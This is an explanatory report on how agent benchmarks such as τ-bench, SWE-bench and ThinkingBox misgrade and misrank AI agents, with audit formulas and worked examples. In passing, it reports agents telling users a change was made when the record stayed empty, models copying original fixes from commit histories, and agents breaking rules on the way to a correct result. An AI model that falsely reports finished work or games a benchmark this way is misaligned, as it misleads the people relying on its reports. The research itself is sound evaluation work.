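In the original τ-bench airline set, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, according to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton. A companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers the other 26 tasks and lists the reasons for excluding the rest:

- Some answer keys are wrong, with errors such as the wrong passenger details.
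- Some keys contradict the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the agent must not cancel.
- Some task descriptions are ambiguous.
- Some tasks refer to past dates, which makes the requested action impossible.

Only the ambiguous descriptions clearly penalise one valid solution in favour of another, because an agent can choose a reasonable reading that differs from the one in the key. When the key is wrong or breaks the policy, a correct agent also loses credit, but the reference it differs from isn't a valid solution. Adding accepted paths wouldn't be enough to fix those tasks, because the wrong answer would still pass. When the dates make the action impossible, there may be no valid run to credit. HAL doesn't break the 24 tasks down by fault, so the share that involves valid alternatives is unknown.

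Each page lists 13 agents, whose average score is 44% on all 50 tasks and 62% on the 26 clean ones. If both pages list the same agents, they passed about 25% of the excluded tasks. The faults probably account for much of this difference, but the excluded tasks may also be harder.

Sierra's *τ-Bench* documentation lists more than 75 task fixes across the airline, retail and banking domains, based on Cuadron and colleagues' analysis. The fixes include removing incorrect expected actions and clarifying ambiguous instructions.

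### Runs that the grader never scored

In November 2026, Liu showed that a leaderboard can misrank agents even if every answer key is right. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two *scaffolds*, the software that runs a model as an agent. Tool-Calling was written for this benchmark, while the Generalist is meant for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling.

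τ-bench grades a run only once the conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited without waiting for a reply. As a result, the grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's, and HAL stored the rest as failures.

When Liu graded the ungraded runs by the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. Across 27 sets of results, 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings reversed. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, so some of the restored credit may have gone to agents that did very little. The evidence is stronger for tasks that require a change to the database, where accuracy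 rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 previously ungraded runs that passed those tasks contained the required change.

Liu found several other errors on HAL and on τ²-bench's own leaderboard. Few of them concern valid alternatives:

| Error | Effect | Does it concern valid alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| The grader skipped runs with an unexpected ending | A 13-point gap that closed to a tie | Partly: valid runs lost credit, but not for differing from a reference solution |
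| HAL counted some model calls twice | Double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs | No |
| HAL stored the grader's replayed actions as the agent's | 68% of 2,334 airline records affected | No |
| τ²-bench changed the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, in both directions | Possibly, for some tasks |
| τ²-bench corrected its grading code for banking tasks | 4 of 136 pairwise orderings reversed | Unclear |
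| Regrading omitted the user's tools on some telecom runs | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points | No |

The change to the airline criteria reversed the order of GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The banking correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

The stored grader actions didn't affect HAL's scores, but they could mislead anyone who later compared the recorded paths with the reference. 58 of the records contain the complete reference sequence even though the agent made no tool calls, so a path grader would give those agents a perfect match score.

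HAL's maintainers reproduced the three errors on their leaderboard and added notices within five weeks of Liu's report. The published scores and costs have stayed the same.

Xiao and Cai found a simpler error in a tax task from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests. The scorer deleted decimal points before reading an amount, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Fixing this raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, though the references and the models' answers stayed the same.

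### Tests written for one particular fix

Coding benchmarks usually grade an agent's code by running tests on it, rather than comparing it with a single expected version. SWE-bench takes its tasks from resolved bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the original report or request and the old code, but not the tests. It passes if its change passes the tests that the original fix passed and doesn't break anything that worked before.

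This accepts any working solution in principle, but developers often wrote the tests to check one particular fix. Some tests depend on details of that fix, so they partly grade a solution on whether it matches the reference. One task is to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original developer created but the task description doesn't mention. A working solution that uses another name fails as soon as the tests try to import get_annotation.

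OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such problems, choosing 500 tasks after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

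| Fault | Share of audited tasks (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the original fix | 35.5 | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description omits | 18.8 | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1 | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4 | 82 |

Only the first row concerns valid alternatives, because its tests reject other ways of doing the requested work. The tests in the second row require work beyond the request. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check fixes for two others.

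These percentages apply only to tasks that o3 found hard. The 49 tasks are about 10% of the full benchmark. The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and a model can pass an overly specific test by luck or from memory.

A model trained on the original fix may reproduce the names the tests expect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software. Such tests can therefore rank a model that has memorised the reference above one that solves the problem independently.

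OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew this advice after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

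Only some of these tasks reject valid alternatives. OpenAI names four main faults: tests that require unstated details, descriptions that omit requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that check too little. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves at most 24.7% of tasks where the main problem was overly strict tests, and the true share should be lower because this figure also includes tasks with faulty descriptions.

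A separate audit, in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. Some tests required the exact class names from the original code. Faros' *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* says the most common fault is hidden tests that are stricter than the task, but this could also include cases where the task description omits a requirement.

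Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, but the maximum would be about 75% if models failed every task that the engineers judged broken for a reason other than weak tests. The models that passed such tasks may have inferred the expected names from nearby code or seen the original fix.

### What a check of the result can miss

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A commit history records every change to a program, so it can contain the original fix, which a model can then copy without having memorised it. A copied fix passes the tests just as an independent one does, so someone has to examine what the agent did to detect the copying.

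Process violations and lucky successes are also reasons to check the path, and result checks can be incomplete. In an office task from TheAgentCompany, the agent must tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the right totals but reversed the judgments about the budget, and the grader gave them full marks. In WorkArena++, a scheduling task allows at most one hour between requests, but its grader allows 24 hours. These faults raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so a benchmark with both can produce a plausible average while misjudging many runs.

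Running each task repeatedly can show whether an agent succeeded by luck, even if no one inspects its path. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 passed 57.4% of its attempts but passed all 20 attempts on only 17.6% of tasks. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 66.5% and 47.5%. But repetition won't expose an agent that breaks a rule in the same way every time and still reaches the right result.

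### Correct-looking calls that leave a wrong database

The tasks in that study belong to ThinkingBox-Bench, which Microsoft built to catch agents that appear to finish a job but don't. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and tells the traveller it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty.

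ThinkingBox resets its database before every attempt and inspects the records afterwards. A run passes only if every check does:

*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

Each *c* is 1 if a check passes and 0 if it fails, so one wrong record makes the whole run fail. In the hotel task, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must have the right status. An agent can still pass if it reads the ticket first, skips an unnecessary look at the customer's profile or retries a failed lookup. While building the benchmark, Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls.

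They then sorted the failed runs by their main visible problem. On average, 79.9% involved a tool error or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. In another 10.3%, the agent successfully made a change but left the wrong result, for example by updating the wrong record. Multiplying this share by each model's failure rate shows how often it happened across all attempts:

| Model | Attempts failed (%) | Failures with a wrong change (%) | All attempts with a wrong change (%) |
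|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 80.7 | 27.8 | 22.4 |
| Grok-4.3 | 85.6 | 22.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Some of these runs, like Agent Y's refund, would score well under a rule that checks only tool names, and that rule could give o3-pro far more undeserved credit than Claude Opus 5. But a path grader that also compared arguments would detect an update to the wrong record, so these results are evidence against loose matching more than against reference paths in general.

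ThinkingBox also uses a reference. In the hotel task, the grader compares a *hash*, a short code computed from the database, with the hash of one expected version. Any difference in the data covered by the hash makes the run fail. Unless the tools standardise the text, an agent that wrote "away from ice machines and elevators" instead of "away from elevators and ice machines" would fail, even though both are valid. Microsoft avoids this problem for the agent's reply by asking a model judge whether it tells the customer, in any wording, that the room is subject to availability.

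## When a reference reverses the ranking of two agents

Every grading method described so far denies credit to some valid work, even when it checks only the end state. This lowers scores, but it changes the ranking of two agents only if the better agent loses enough more credit than the other to erase its lead.

### The condition for a misranking

Suppose that every step that matches the reference is valid. An agent's true validity, *V*, is then its match score plus its uncredited valid share:

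V = M + η

Agent A is better than Agent B if M_A + η_A is greater than M_B + η_B, which is the same as saying that M_B − M_A is less than η_A − η_B. The grader ranks A below B if M_B − M_A is greater than zero. A misranking therefore happens exactly when

0 < M_B − M_A < η_A − η_B

B must lead on matches, and A's additional uncredited work must outweigh that lead. Here is an example:

| | A | B |
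|---|---|---|
| Steps that match the reference | 70% | 80% |
| Steps that are valid but don't match | 20% | 2% |
| All valid steps | 90% | 82% |
| Ten-step runs that match throughout | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Ten-step runs that are valid throughout | 34.9% | 13.7% |

B leads by 10 points on matches, but A has 18 points more uncredited valid work. The last two rows raise each share to the tenth power, which assumes the steps are independent. Under exact matching, B appears to complete almost four times as many runs as A, but A actually completes two and a half times as many as B.

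If both agents had an uncredited share of 11% instead, their true validity would be 81% and 91%. The grader would underrate both but still rank them correctly. The ranking is also correct if the reference covers the same proportion of each agent's valid steps. *GUI-Libra*'s bound on live success similarly implies that the match score is informative when η is small or stable across agents.

Graders also give undeserved credit, as the rule that compared only tool names did for Agent Y. If *f* is the share of steps or runs that the grader wrongly credits, true validity is M − f + η, and the condition becomes

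0 < M_B − M_A < (η_A − η_B) + (f_B − f_A)

B can now come out ahead even if neither agent ever takes an uncredited path, because the grader overlooks more of B's mistakes.

### Steps that depend on each other

An agent's action changes what it sees next, so one departure from the usual path can lead to another. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) measured this on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tool-use tasks that 22 models each attempted three times. For each task, Lee collected the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. After a call to a tool outside this set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to also be outside it.

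When mismatches cluster in fewer runs, more runs have none. If A's and B's mismatches clustered this strongly, about 6.5% of A's ten-step runs and 17.6% of B's would match the reference throughout. B's share is still higher, but both shares are much higher than they would be if mismatches were independent.

An average step-match score can also hide how often an agent matches the whole reference path. An agent that matches every step on half of its tasks and 40% of steps on the rest also averages 70%. It would score lower than B on steps but easily beat it on fully matched runs.

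Recovery from errors can change which agent is better. The table assumes that one invalid step ruins a run. If A never recovers and B recovers from three-quarters of its invalid steps, A completes 35% of ten-step runs and B completes 63%. B is then the better agent, and exact matching ranks it first, although it doesn't measure recovery.

The condition applies to whole runs even when their steps aren't independent, with *M* as the share that match the reference and *η* as the share that succeed another way.

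Lee also found evidence that departures are often a bad sign. In 488 cases where the same model sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same task, the successful runs stayed closer to the common set of tools, by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee concludes that drifting from the common path causes failure. But the difference became significant only about three-quarters of the way through the runs, so another explanation is that agents that are already struggling start trying other tools.

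### The seven cases compared

The condition applies only loosely to the translation cases, because BLEU scores and human ratings use different units. We can still ask whether one system loses more credit than another for equally good work.

| Case | Closest example of a reversal | Did unequal loss of credit cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | People preferred Systran to Valencia's system on parliamentary speeches, and BLEU reversed the order | Probably, since the order was right on editorials |
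| Extra references | Ordinary references put the worst of three German systems first, and paraphrases corrected this | Yes, because only the references changed |
| Learned metrics | Metrics preferred machine translations of novels, and readers preferred the published ones | Possibly, but the metrics used no reference translation |
| Recorded demonstrations | GUI-Libra-8B matched more web steps than GPT-4.1 but scored slightly lower on live sites | Unknown, because the tasks differed |
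| Several accepted paths | MindAct came first on recordings and last on live key nodes | Unknown, because the websites had changed too |
| Model judges | None found | No general bias against alternatives appeared in a small sample |
| End-state grading | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied on the original airline tasks, and Opus led by 10 points on corrected ones | Partly at most, because the corrections fixed other faults too |

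The evidence is strongest in translation, where researchers could score the same output against different references. In 2005, BLEU gave a low score to the entry that people rated highest. This is similar to the Systran result, although the 2005 entry was unusual because humans had edited it.

The GUI-Libra example is weaker than it looks. GUI-Libra-8B led GPT-4.1 by 10.4 points on recorded steps. For lost credit alone to explain the reversal, the share of steps that were valid but got no credit would have to be more than 10.4 points higher for GPT-4.1 than for GUI-Libra-8B, and nobody has counted those steps. GPT-4.1's live lead of 1.7 points is also an average over two model judges. One scored GPT-4.1 at 22.7% and GUI-Libra-8B at 19.3%, and the other scored both at 36.7%.

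TRAJECT-Bench (He et al.) allows a closer comparison because it reports exact matches and correct final answers for the same models and tasks. On tasks where each call depends on an earlier one, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fifth of ten models by exact match and first by correct answers. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the most exact matches. It also compares a pair of models on the harder version of the tasks with independent calls.

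| Tasks | Model | Exact match (%) | Correct answer (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent calls | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82.5 | 82.3 | −0.2 |
| Dependent calls | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7 | 84.8 | +4.1 |
| Independent calls, hard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.6 | 26.3 | +4.7 |
| Independent calls, hard | gpt-oss-120b | 17.4 | 38.7 | +21.3 |

If we count every run with a correct answer as valid, the last column equals η − f, and both pairs meet the condition. DeepSeek's difference is negative because exact match compares only tool names, so a run can match and still give a wrong answer. But a correct answer doesn't prove the path was valid, and some of gpt-oss-120b's 21 points may come from answering from memory.

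End-state checks also reject some valid work. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 of them (10.7%), the agent had completed the task but the checker had rejected it. The 16 included 5 of the 23 audited runs from WebArena and 8 of the 57 from OSWorld, but none of the 24 from WorkArena.

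Such errors don't necessarily change a ranking. If the same share *s* of every agent's failures were really successes, true validity would be M + s(1 − M), which rises with M, so the order would stay the same. If *s* were 10.7%, scores of 40% and 42% would become 46.4% and 48.2%. The order could change only if the share differed between agents, and the audit doesn't give separate rates for each agent.

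Some leaderboard reversals are also noise. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, looked at the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified after other researchers rechecked their passing solutions with stricter tests. The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs.

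### Why some agents lose more credit

An agent that learned from the same kind of data as the reference is more likely to make the same choices, as the statistical systems did when they beat Systran on parliamentary speeches. For the GUI-Libra models, the effect on η is an inference, because nobody has checked how many of the other models' departures from the reference were valid.

Translation provides fairly direct evidence that a reference set can favour one of its sources despite a fairly balanced mixture. GPT-5.5 ranked much higher against machine-made references that it had partly written than it did with human raters. Kanojia and colleagues had checked that no single system dominated the set. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the sources were represented, was 2.54 bits out of a possible 3.

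For agents, the effect is inferred from similarities in how related models behave. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on τ-bench and τ²-bench. It separated the tools that every successful model used on a task from the optional ones. To cancel a flight, for example, every agent must call cancel_reservation, but only some first call get_reservation_details to check the booking. If the reference included that check, exact matching would fail every agent that skipped it.

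On a combined measure of tool habits, pairs of models from the same family were 5.9 percentage points more similar than pairs from different families. In a controlled experiment, training one model on another's output made its habits more like that model's and less like a third model's. Family isn't the only influence, since Kimi-K2 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of optional tool choices in thinking mode but only 70.2% without it. Yang and colleagues did not score any agents against a reference made by a related model.

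Training an agent on match scores can raise its score without making it any better, by replacing valid steps that earned no credit with steps that match the reference. Suppose 70% of an agent's steps match the reference and another 12% are valid but don't match. If training converts 10 of those 12 percentage points into matches, the agent becomes Agent B. Its match score rises to 80%, while its share of valid steps stays at 82%.

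This example is hypothetical, but translation researchers have evidence of tuning's effects. COMET-22 ranked systems better after the researchers excluded those that developers had probably tuned to learned metrics. For agents, *TIER* (2026) reports that rewards based on a reference path fail on tasks that combine many tools because they penalise valid alternatives, and that rewards based only on the final answer fail because they give too little feedback. *TIER* instead rewards calls that have the right format and run successfully, along with a correct answer. This gives credit for different routes, but a call can run successfully even if the agent didn't have permission to make it.

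A reference can penalise systems that are more able than its author. Machine systems beat human references in the 2024 translation contest, and Kim and colleagues found an earlier case in 2023, when the Chinese-to-English reference came twelfth of 16. The evidence for agents is thinner. Larger models lost credit in ToolSandbox by recalling coordinates instead of looking them up, but its designers did not measure how much. If better agents generally know more shortcuts, a fixed reference will penalise the best agents most.

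### When the result is better than the reference

A reference can also hide differences by capping scores. If the task is to make a program faster, a grader may pass any solution as fast as the reference and give no extra credit to one that is ten times faster.

Dong and colleagues re-scored existing runs from five benchmarks that measure a quantity, such as speed or a contest score. Between 4% and 71% of the runs beat the reference. Their alternative score is

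score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Here *J* is the agent's result, *J_base* a weak baseline and *J_ref* the reference. Scores are limited to between 0 and 3, and invalid solutions get 0. If the reference doubles the baseline's speed, a solution that also doubles it scores 1 and one that quadruples it scores 2. A solution 16 times as fast as the baseline would score 4 without the limit, so it gets 3.

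The effect was clearest on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Its official score divides the top ten models into three groups that differ by more than chance. Grading each contest only by whether a model reached the median human's level put all ten models in one group. The new score restored the three groups, but giving partial credit for results below the human level did not.

A higher pass mark was not a good substitute. Requiring models to match the contest winner split the newer top ten into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every contest.

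Extra credit above the reference helps only if agents often beat it. On MLE-bench, where 11% of runs beat the reference, the pass/fail score separated the top ten into four groups and the new score separated them into three. In many tasks, such as issuing a correct refund, an agent can't exceed the reference. Dong and colleagues found that only 18 of the 89 tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared a quantity with a threshold.

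They reran 13 of those tasks with four models, three of which tied on the pass/fail score. On one task, which was to speed up a portfolio calculation, every run by the three tied models passed. But Claude Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting program, while the other two models' median solutions were 1.3 times as fast, about the same as the reference.

A ceiling can reverse a ranking as well as create a tie. Suppose A scores 3 and 0.5 on two tasks, while B scores 1 on both. A has the higher average, 1.75 to 1, but a ceiling of 1 lowers A's average to 0.75 and puts B ahead. The condition has the same form as before, with the value above the ceiling in place of *η*. The reversal isn't always a misranking, because a company that needs every job to meet a minimum standard would rightly prefer B.

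Removing the ceiling doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two sets of scoring rules. GSO gives a correct solution one point if it is at least as fast as the reference and zero otherwise. SWE-fficiency divides the solution's speedup by the reference's, so the ratio can exceed 1, but it averages the ratios with a harmonic mean, which gives low ratios a lot of weight. An agent that achieves twice the reference's speedup on nine tasks and a tenth of the reference's speedup on a tenth task scores 0.69, while an agent that matches the reference on all ten scores 1.

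Translation metrics can also underrate translations that are better than the reference. Kim and colleagues describe a method called RESUME, which subtracts a baseline for the reference from a metric's score so that these translations can get fairer scores.

### Checking the result and the path

Testers can often run an agent's code or inspect the database it leaves behind, which isn't possible with a translation. This makes it easier to find out whether an unusual path worked. But an agent can do harm on the way to a correct result, so checking only the result may give it undeserved credit.

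Giving credit to runs that reach the required outcomes but break rules can also change rankings. In BABA-Bench's patient-advocacy cases, Vasudevan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of runs, more than any other model, but broke a rule in 36% of those runs. GPT-5.6 Terra broke a rule in only 14% of its successful runs. Kimi K3 fell from fourth place to a tie for seventh when runs also had to follow the rules. Rule-breaking rose from 11% of successful runs on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest.

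A violation can also be trivial, like the skipped calculator in *Willful Disobedience*, so a grader needs to know how serious each violation is to score it sensibly.

Accepting more paths can also lead a grader to pass bad runs. *CIPO* (2026) gives a model judge the reference path as one possible solution and accepts other tools that do the same job. On tasks with more than five reference tools, the judge can also mark a run as partly complete if it covers the main stages, and the main success rate counts these runs as successes. Accepting equivalent tools should reduce *η*, but counting partly complete runs as successes may increase *f*. *CIPO* also records a stricter rate that excludes them.

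### When a reference is good enough

A reference path works well when the task requires that path, as with a mandatory policy check before a payment. It also works for ranking agents that lose similar amounts of credit for valid alternatives. Similar losses are more likely between two versions of one agent than between agents from different developers, although a new version can learn new shortcuts.

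A large lead is also more reliable than a small one. In MobiBench's phone tasks, grading against a single path lowered agents' scores by at most 16.09 points. On similar tasks, an agent that leads by more than about 16 points should still rank higher when valid alternatives are accepted, even if the single path lowered only the other agent's score. That limit comes from one benchmark's agents and tasks, so it is only a rough guide elsewhere.

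Short tasks also give agents fewer chances to depart from the path or recover from errors. Wang and colleagues found that scores on AgentNetBench's recordings clearly correlated with success on live desktop tasks when agents could take only 15 steps.

Lee found that successful runs used similar tools on 58% of the Toolathlon tasks with enough successful runs to compare. Runs counted as similar if their average overlap was more than 0.6, where overlap is the number of tools two runs share divided by the total number of different tools they use. Two runs that each use four tools and share three have an overlap of exactly 0.6, and neither would pass an exact match against the other. Even for these tasks, a reference should therefore list only the tools a valid run needs.

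Resemblance to the common path may be more useful as a warning than as a grade. Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs that least resemble the common path when they are three-quarters complete would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

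## How to measure the bias

To find out whether a reference favours one agent over another, testers need to know how many of each agent's valid runs it rejects. They can estimate this by checking whether the runs in a random sample of the rejected ones are valid. Several other tests take less work and show where a grader goes wrong, but they don't measure how much credit each agent loses.

### The audit, step by step

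1. Run every agent live on the same tasks and save whatever a reviewer might need, such as tool outputs, screenshots and the final state.
2. Grade every run against the reference, and divide each agent's runs into matches and mismatches.
3. Draw a random sample of mismatches from each agent.
4. Find out which of the sampled runs were valid. For some tasks a program can check the result. For others, experts judge the run from the task and its rules, without seeing the reference, the grader's verdict or the agent's name.
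5. Estimate each agent's valid runs and its false negative rate, and rank the agents again.

The last step uses two formulas:

estimated valid runs = matches + mismatches × (share of the sample that was valid)

false negative rate = estimated valid mismatches / estimated valid runs

The runs have to be live because a recording can't show where an alternative step would have led. Tasks with rules about the path also need an expert or a separate check of those rules, even if a program can check the result.

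### An example with 1,000 runs per agent

Suppose A and B each make 1,000 runs, and reviewers judge 100 mismatches from each.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 620 | 660 |
| Mismatches | 380 | 340 |
| Valid runs among 100 sampled mismatches | 40 | 10 |
| Estimated valid mismatches | 152 | 34 |
| Estimated valid runs | 772 | 694 |
| False negative rate | 19.7% | 4.9% |

The grader put B ahead by 40 runs, but the corrected totals put A ahead by 78. These totals treat every match as valid.

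The gap of 78 is uncertain because the reviewers judged only some of the mismatches. Its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(380² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 340² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 42

so A's lead is probably between 36 and 120 runs. This slightly overstates the uncertainty about these particular runs, because each sample covers more than a quarter of the agent's mismatches. Allowing for that reduces the margin to about 36. But testers usually want to know how the agents would do on further runs, and the 1,000 runs are themselves only a sample of those. Including this second source of error raises the margin to about 53 if the runs are independent. Several attempts at one task are not independent, so it is safer to use a *bootstrap*, which recalculates the gap many times on randomly redrawn sets of tasks.

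Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, did without sampling and had experts judge all 1,302 runs by four web agents. They compared the experts' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own rules, which mostly check the agent's answer or the final page, not its path. On WebArena, the published percentages correspond to these counts out of 78 tasks:

| | Passed by the rules | Accepted by experts |
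|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 33 |

The rules rank Qwen2.5-VL slightly above GPT-4o, while the experts rank GPT-4o higher. With 78 tasks, neither lead is large enough to rule out chance. In one task, an agent answered in a full sentence that the closest national park was Acadia, but the rule accepted only the park's name and rejected the answer.

In the same data, the false negative rate differs from the share of failure verdicts that are wrong. Across the four agents, the rules rejected about 55 of the 119 WebArena runs that experts accepted, a false negative rate of 46%. Those 55 runs were only 24% of the 229 that the rules marked as failures. An audit that reports only the share of failure verdicts that are wrong can make a grader look much better than it is.

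### Why each agent needs its own sample

Each agent's mismatches need a separate audit. Auditing one mixed sample takes less work, but applying its result to every agent can leave the ranking wrong. In the example, 50 of the 200 sampled mismatches were valid, or 25%. Applying that rate to both agents gives A 715 valid runs and B 745, so B is still wrongly ahead, as it would be with any shared rate.

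Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when models mark answers to test questions. He measured each judge by Youden's *J*, the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it marked Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 when it marked Gemma 3's. Fiedler reports that a correction shared between the two models could give a confident result in the wrong direction. Testers need separate samples to show that the error rates are similar before they can share a correction.

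A small sample of rejected runs gives an unreliable estimate of the bias when few of those runs are valid. Medical researchers have the same problem when most patients with a negative test never get the biopsy that would confirm it. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy. The scan's estimated sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) is 77% if 2 of those 40 turn out to have the disease, and 87% if only 1 does.

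B's figures in the agent example have the same weakness, though it is less severe. With 10 valid runs in a sample of 100, B's false negative rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 8%. Even if the sample contained no valid runs, up to about 3% of the mismatches could still be valid.

### Who judges the mismatches

Expert judgments are slow to collect. If two people each spend 15 minutes on a run, the 200 mismatches in the example need 100 hours of work. The reviewers also need to know the subject. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on physics research, the task writers examined GPT-6 Astra's runs to explain its failures, and a second team checked their reports. They found that 9 of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures.

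Dong and colleagues audited 150 failed runs by computer-use agents. To reduce the work, they had two language models label every run first. People then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of the 76 on which they agreed. If both models make the same kind of mistake, only the review of those 30 runs can reveal it.

Two groups of people labelled those 104 runs independently and agreed on 86% of them. One group thought 20% of the failure verdicts were wrong, and the other thought 13% were. The runs were harder to judge than average because they included every case on which the models had disagreed, but the gap between the groups is still large enough to matter in a close comparison. The models' verdicts also depended on the evidence available. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number of valid runs found among the failures fell from 14 to 8 for one model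 and from 10 to 6 for the other.

Experts can also be too generous. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a new expert rechecked 30 apparently successful runs from AgentRewardBench and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to open an item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it opened one that showed a mobile screenshot. If reviewers overlook such details equally often for every agent, the corrected scores will be too high, but the ranking may still be right. If one agent's mistakes are harder to notice, the audit will favour that agent.

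Testers can get more from a small sample by choosing the runs most likely to reveal errors. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes an audit of 120 of 3,759 web-agent runs that oversampled cases where two automatic graders disagreed. The labeller saw neither grader's verdict. Testers then have to give the oversampled cases less weight when they estimate the error rate. If disagreements make up 7% of all runs but half of the sample, counting every sampled run equally would greatly exaggerate that rate.

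### Checking the matches

The example assumed that every match was valid, but whether that holds depends on the benchmark. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a manual check of every run that passed OSWorld-Verified's test scripts found no false positives. But in Lù and colleagues' data, experts rejected 16% of the runs that the rules had passed. False positives are especially likely when a matching rule ignores arguments, as with Agent Y's wrong refund.

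To check for them, reviewers judge a random sample of each agent's matches in the same way, ideally mixed in with the mismatches so that they can't tell which is which. The estimate becomes

estimated valid runs = matches × (valid share of sampled matches) + mismatches × (valid share of sampled mismatches)

If reviewers found 5 invalid runs among 100 sampled matches from each agent, A's total would fall to 741 and B's to 661, so A would still lead by 80. For A's lead to disappear, about 13% of its matches would have to be invalid while all of B's were valid. Even a sample of 50 matches per agent should reveal a difference that large.

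*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another correction, which can use error rates from a separate set of runs that people have judged:

true success rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the share of runs the grader passes, *q*₁ the share of valid runs it passes and *q*₀ the share of invalid runs it rejects. For A in the original example, *p* is 0.62, *q*₀ is 1 and *q*₁ is 620/772, which gives 77.2% as before. The denominator is Youden's *J*, which is close to 0 for a poor grader, so a small error in the estimated rates becomes a large error in the result. Directly sampling matches and mismatches avoids this division.

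### Cheaper tests

Five other tests can narrow down the cause of a bias or show whether it matters:

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reference | Verdicts that depend on which correct path the author chose | Biases that all the references share | More references, and more raters if people do the grading |
| Score independent expert paths | Valid human paths that the grader rejects | Paths that only agents take | Expert time on every task |
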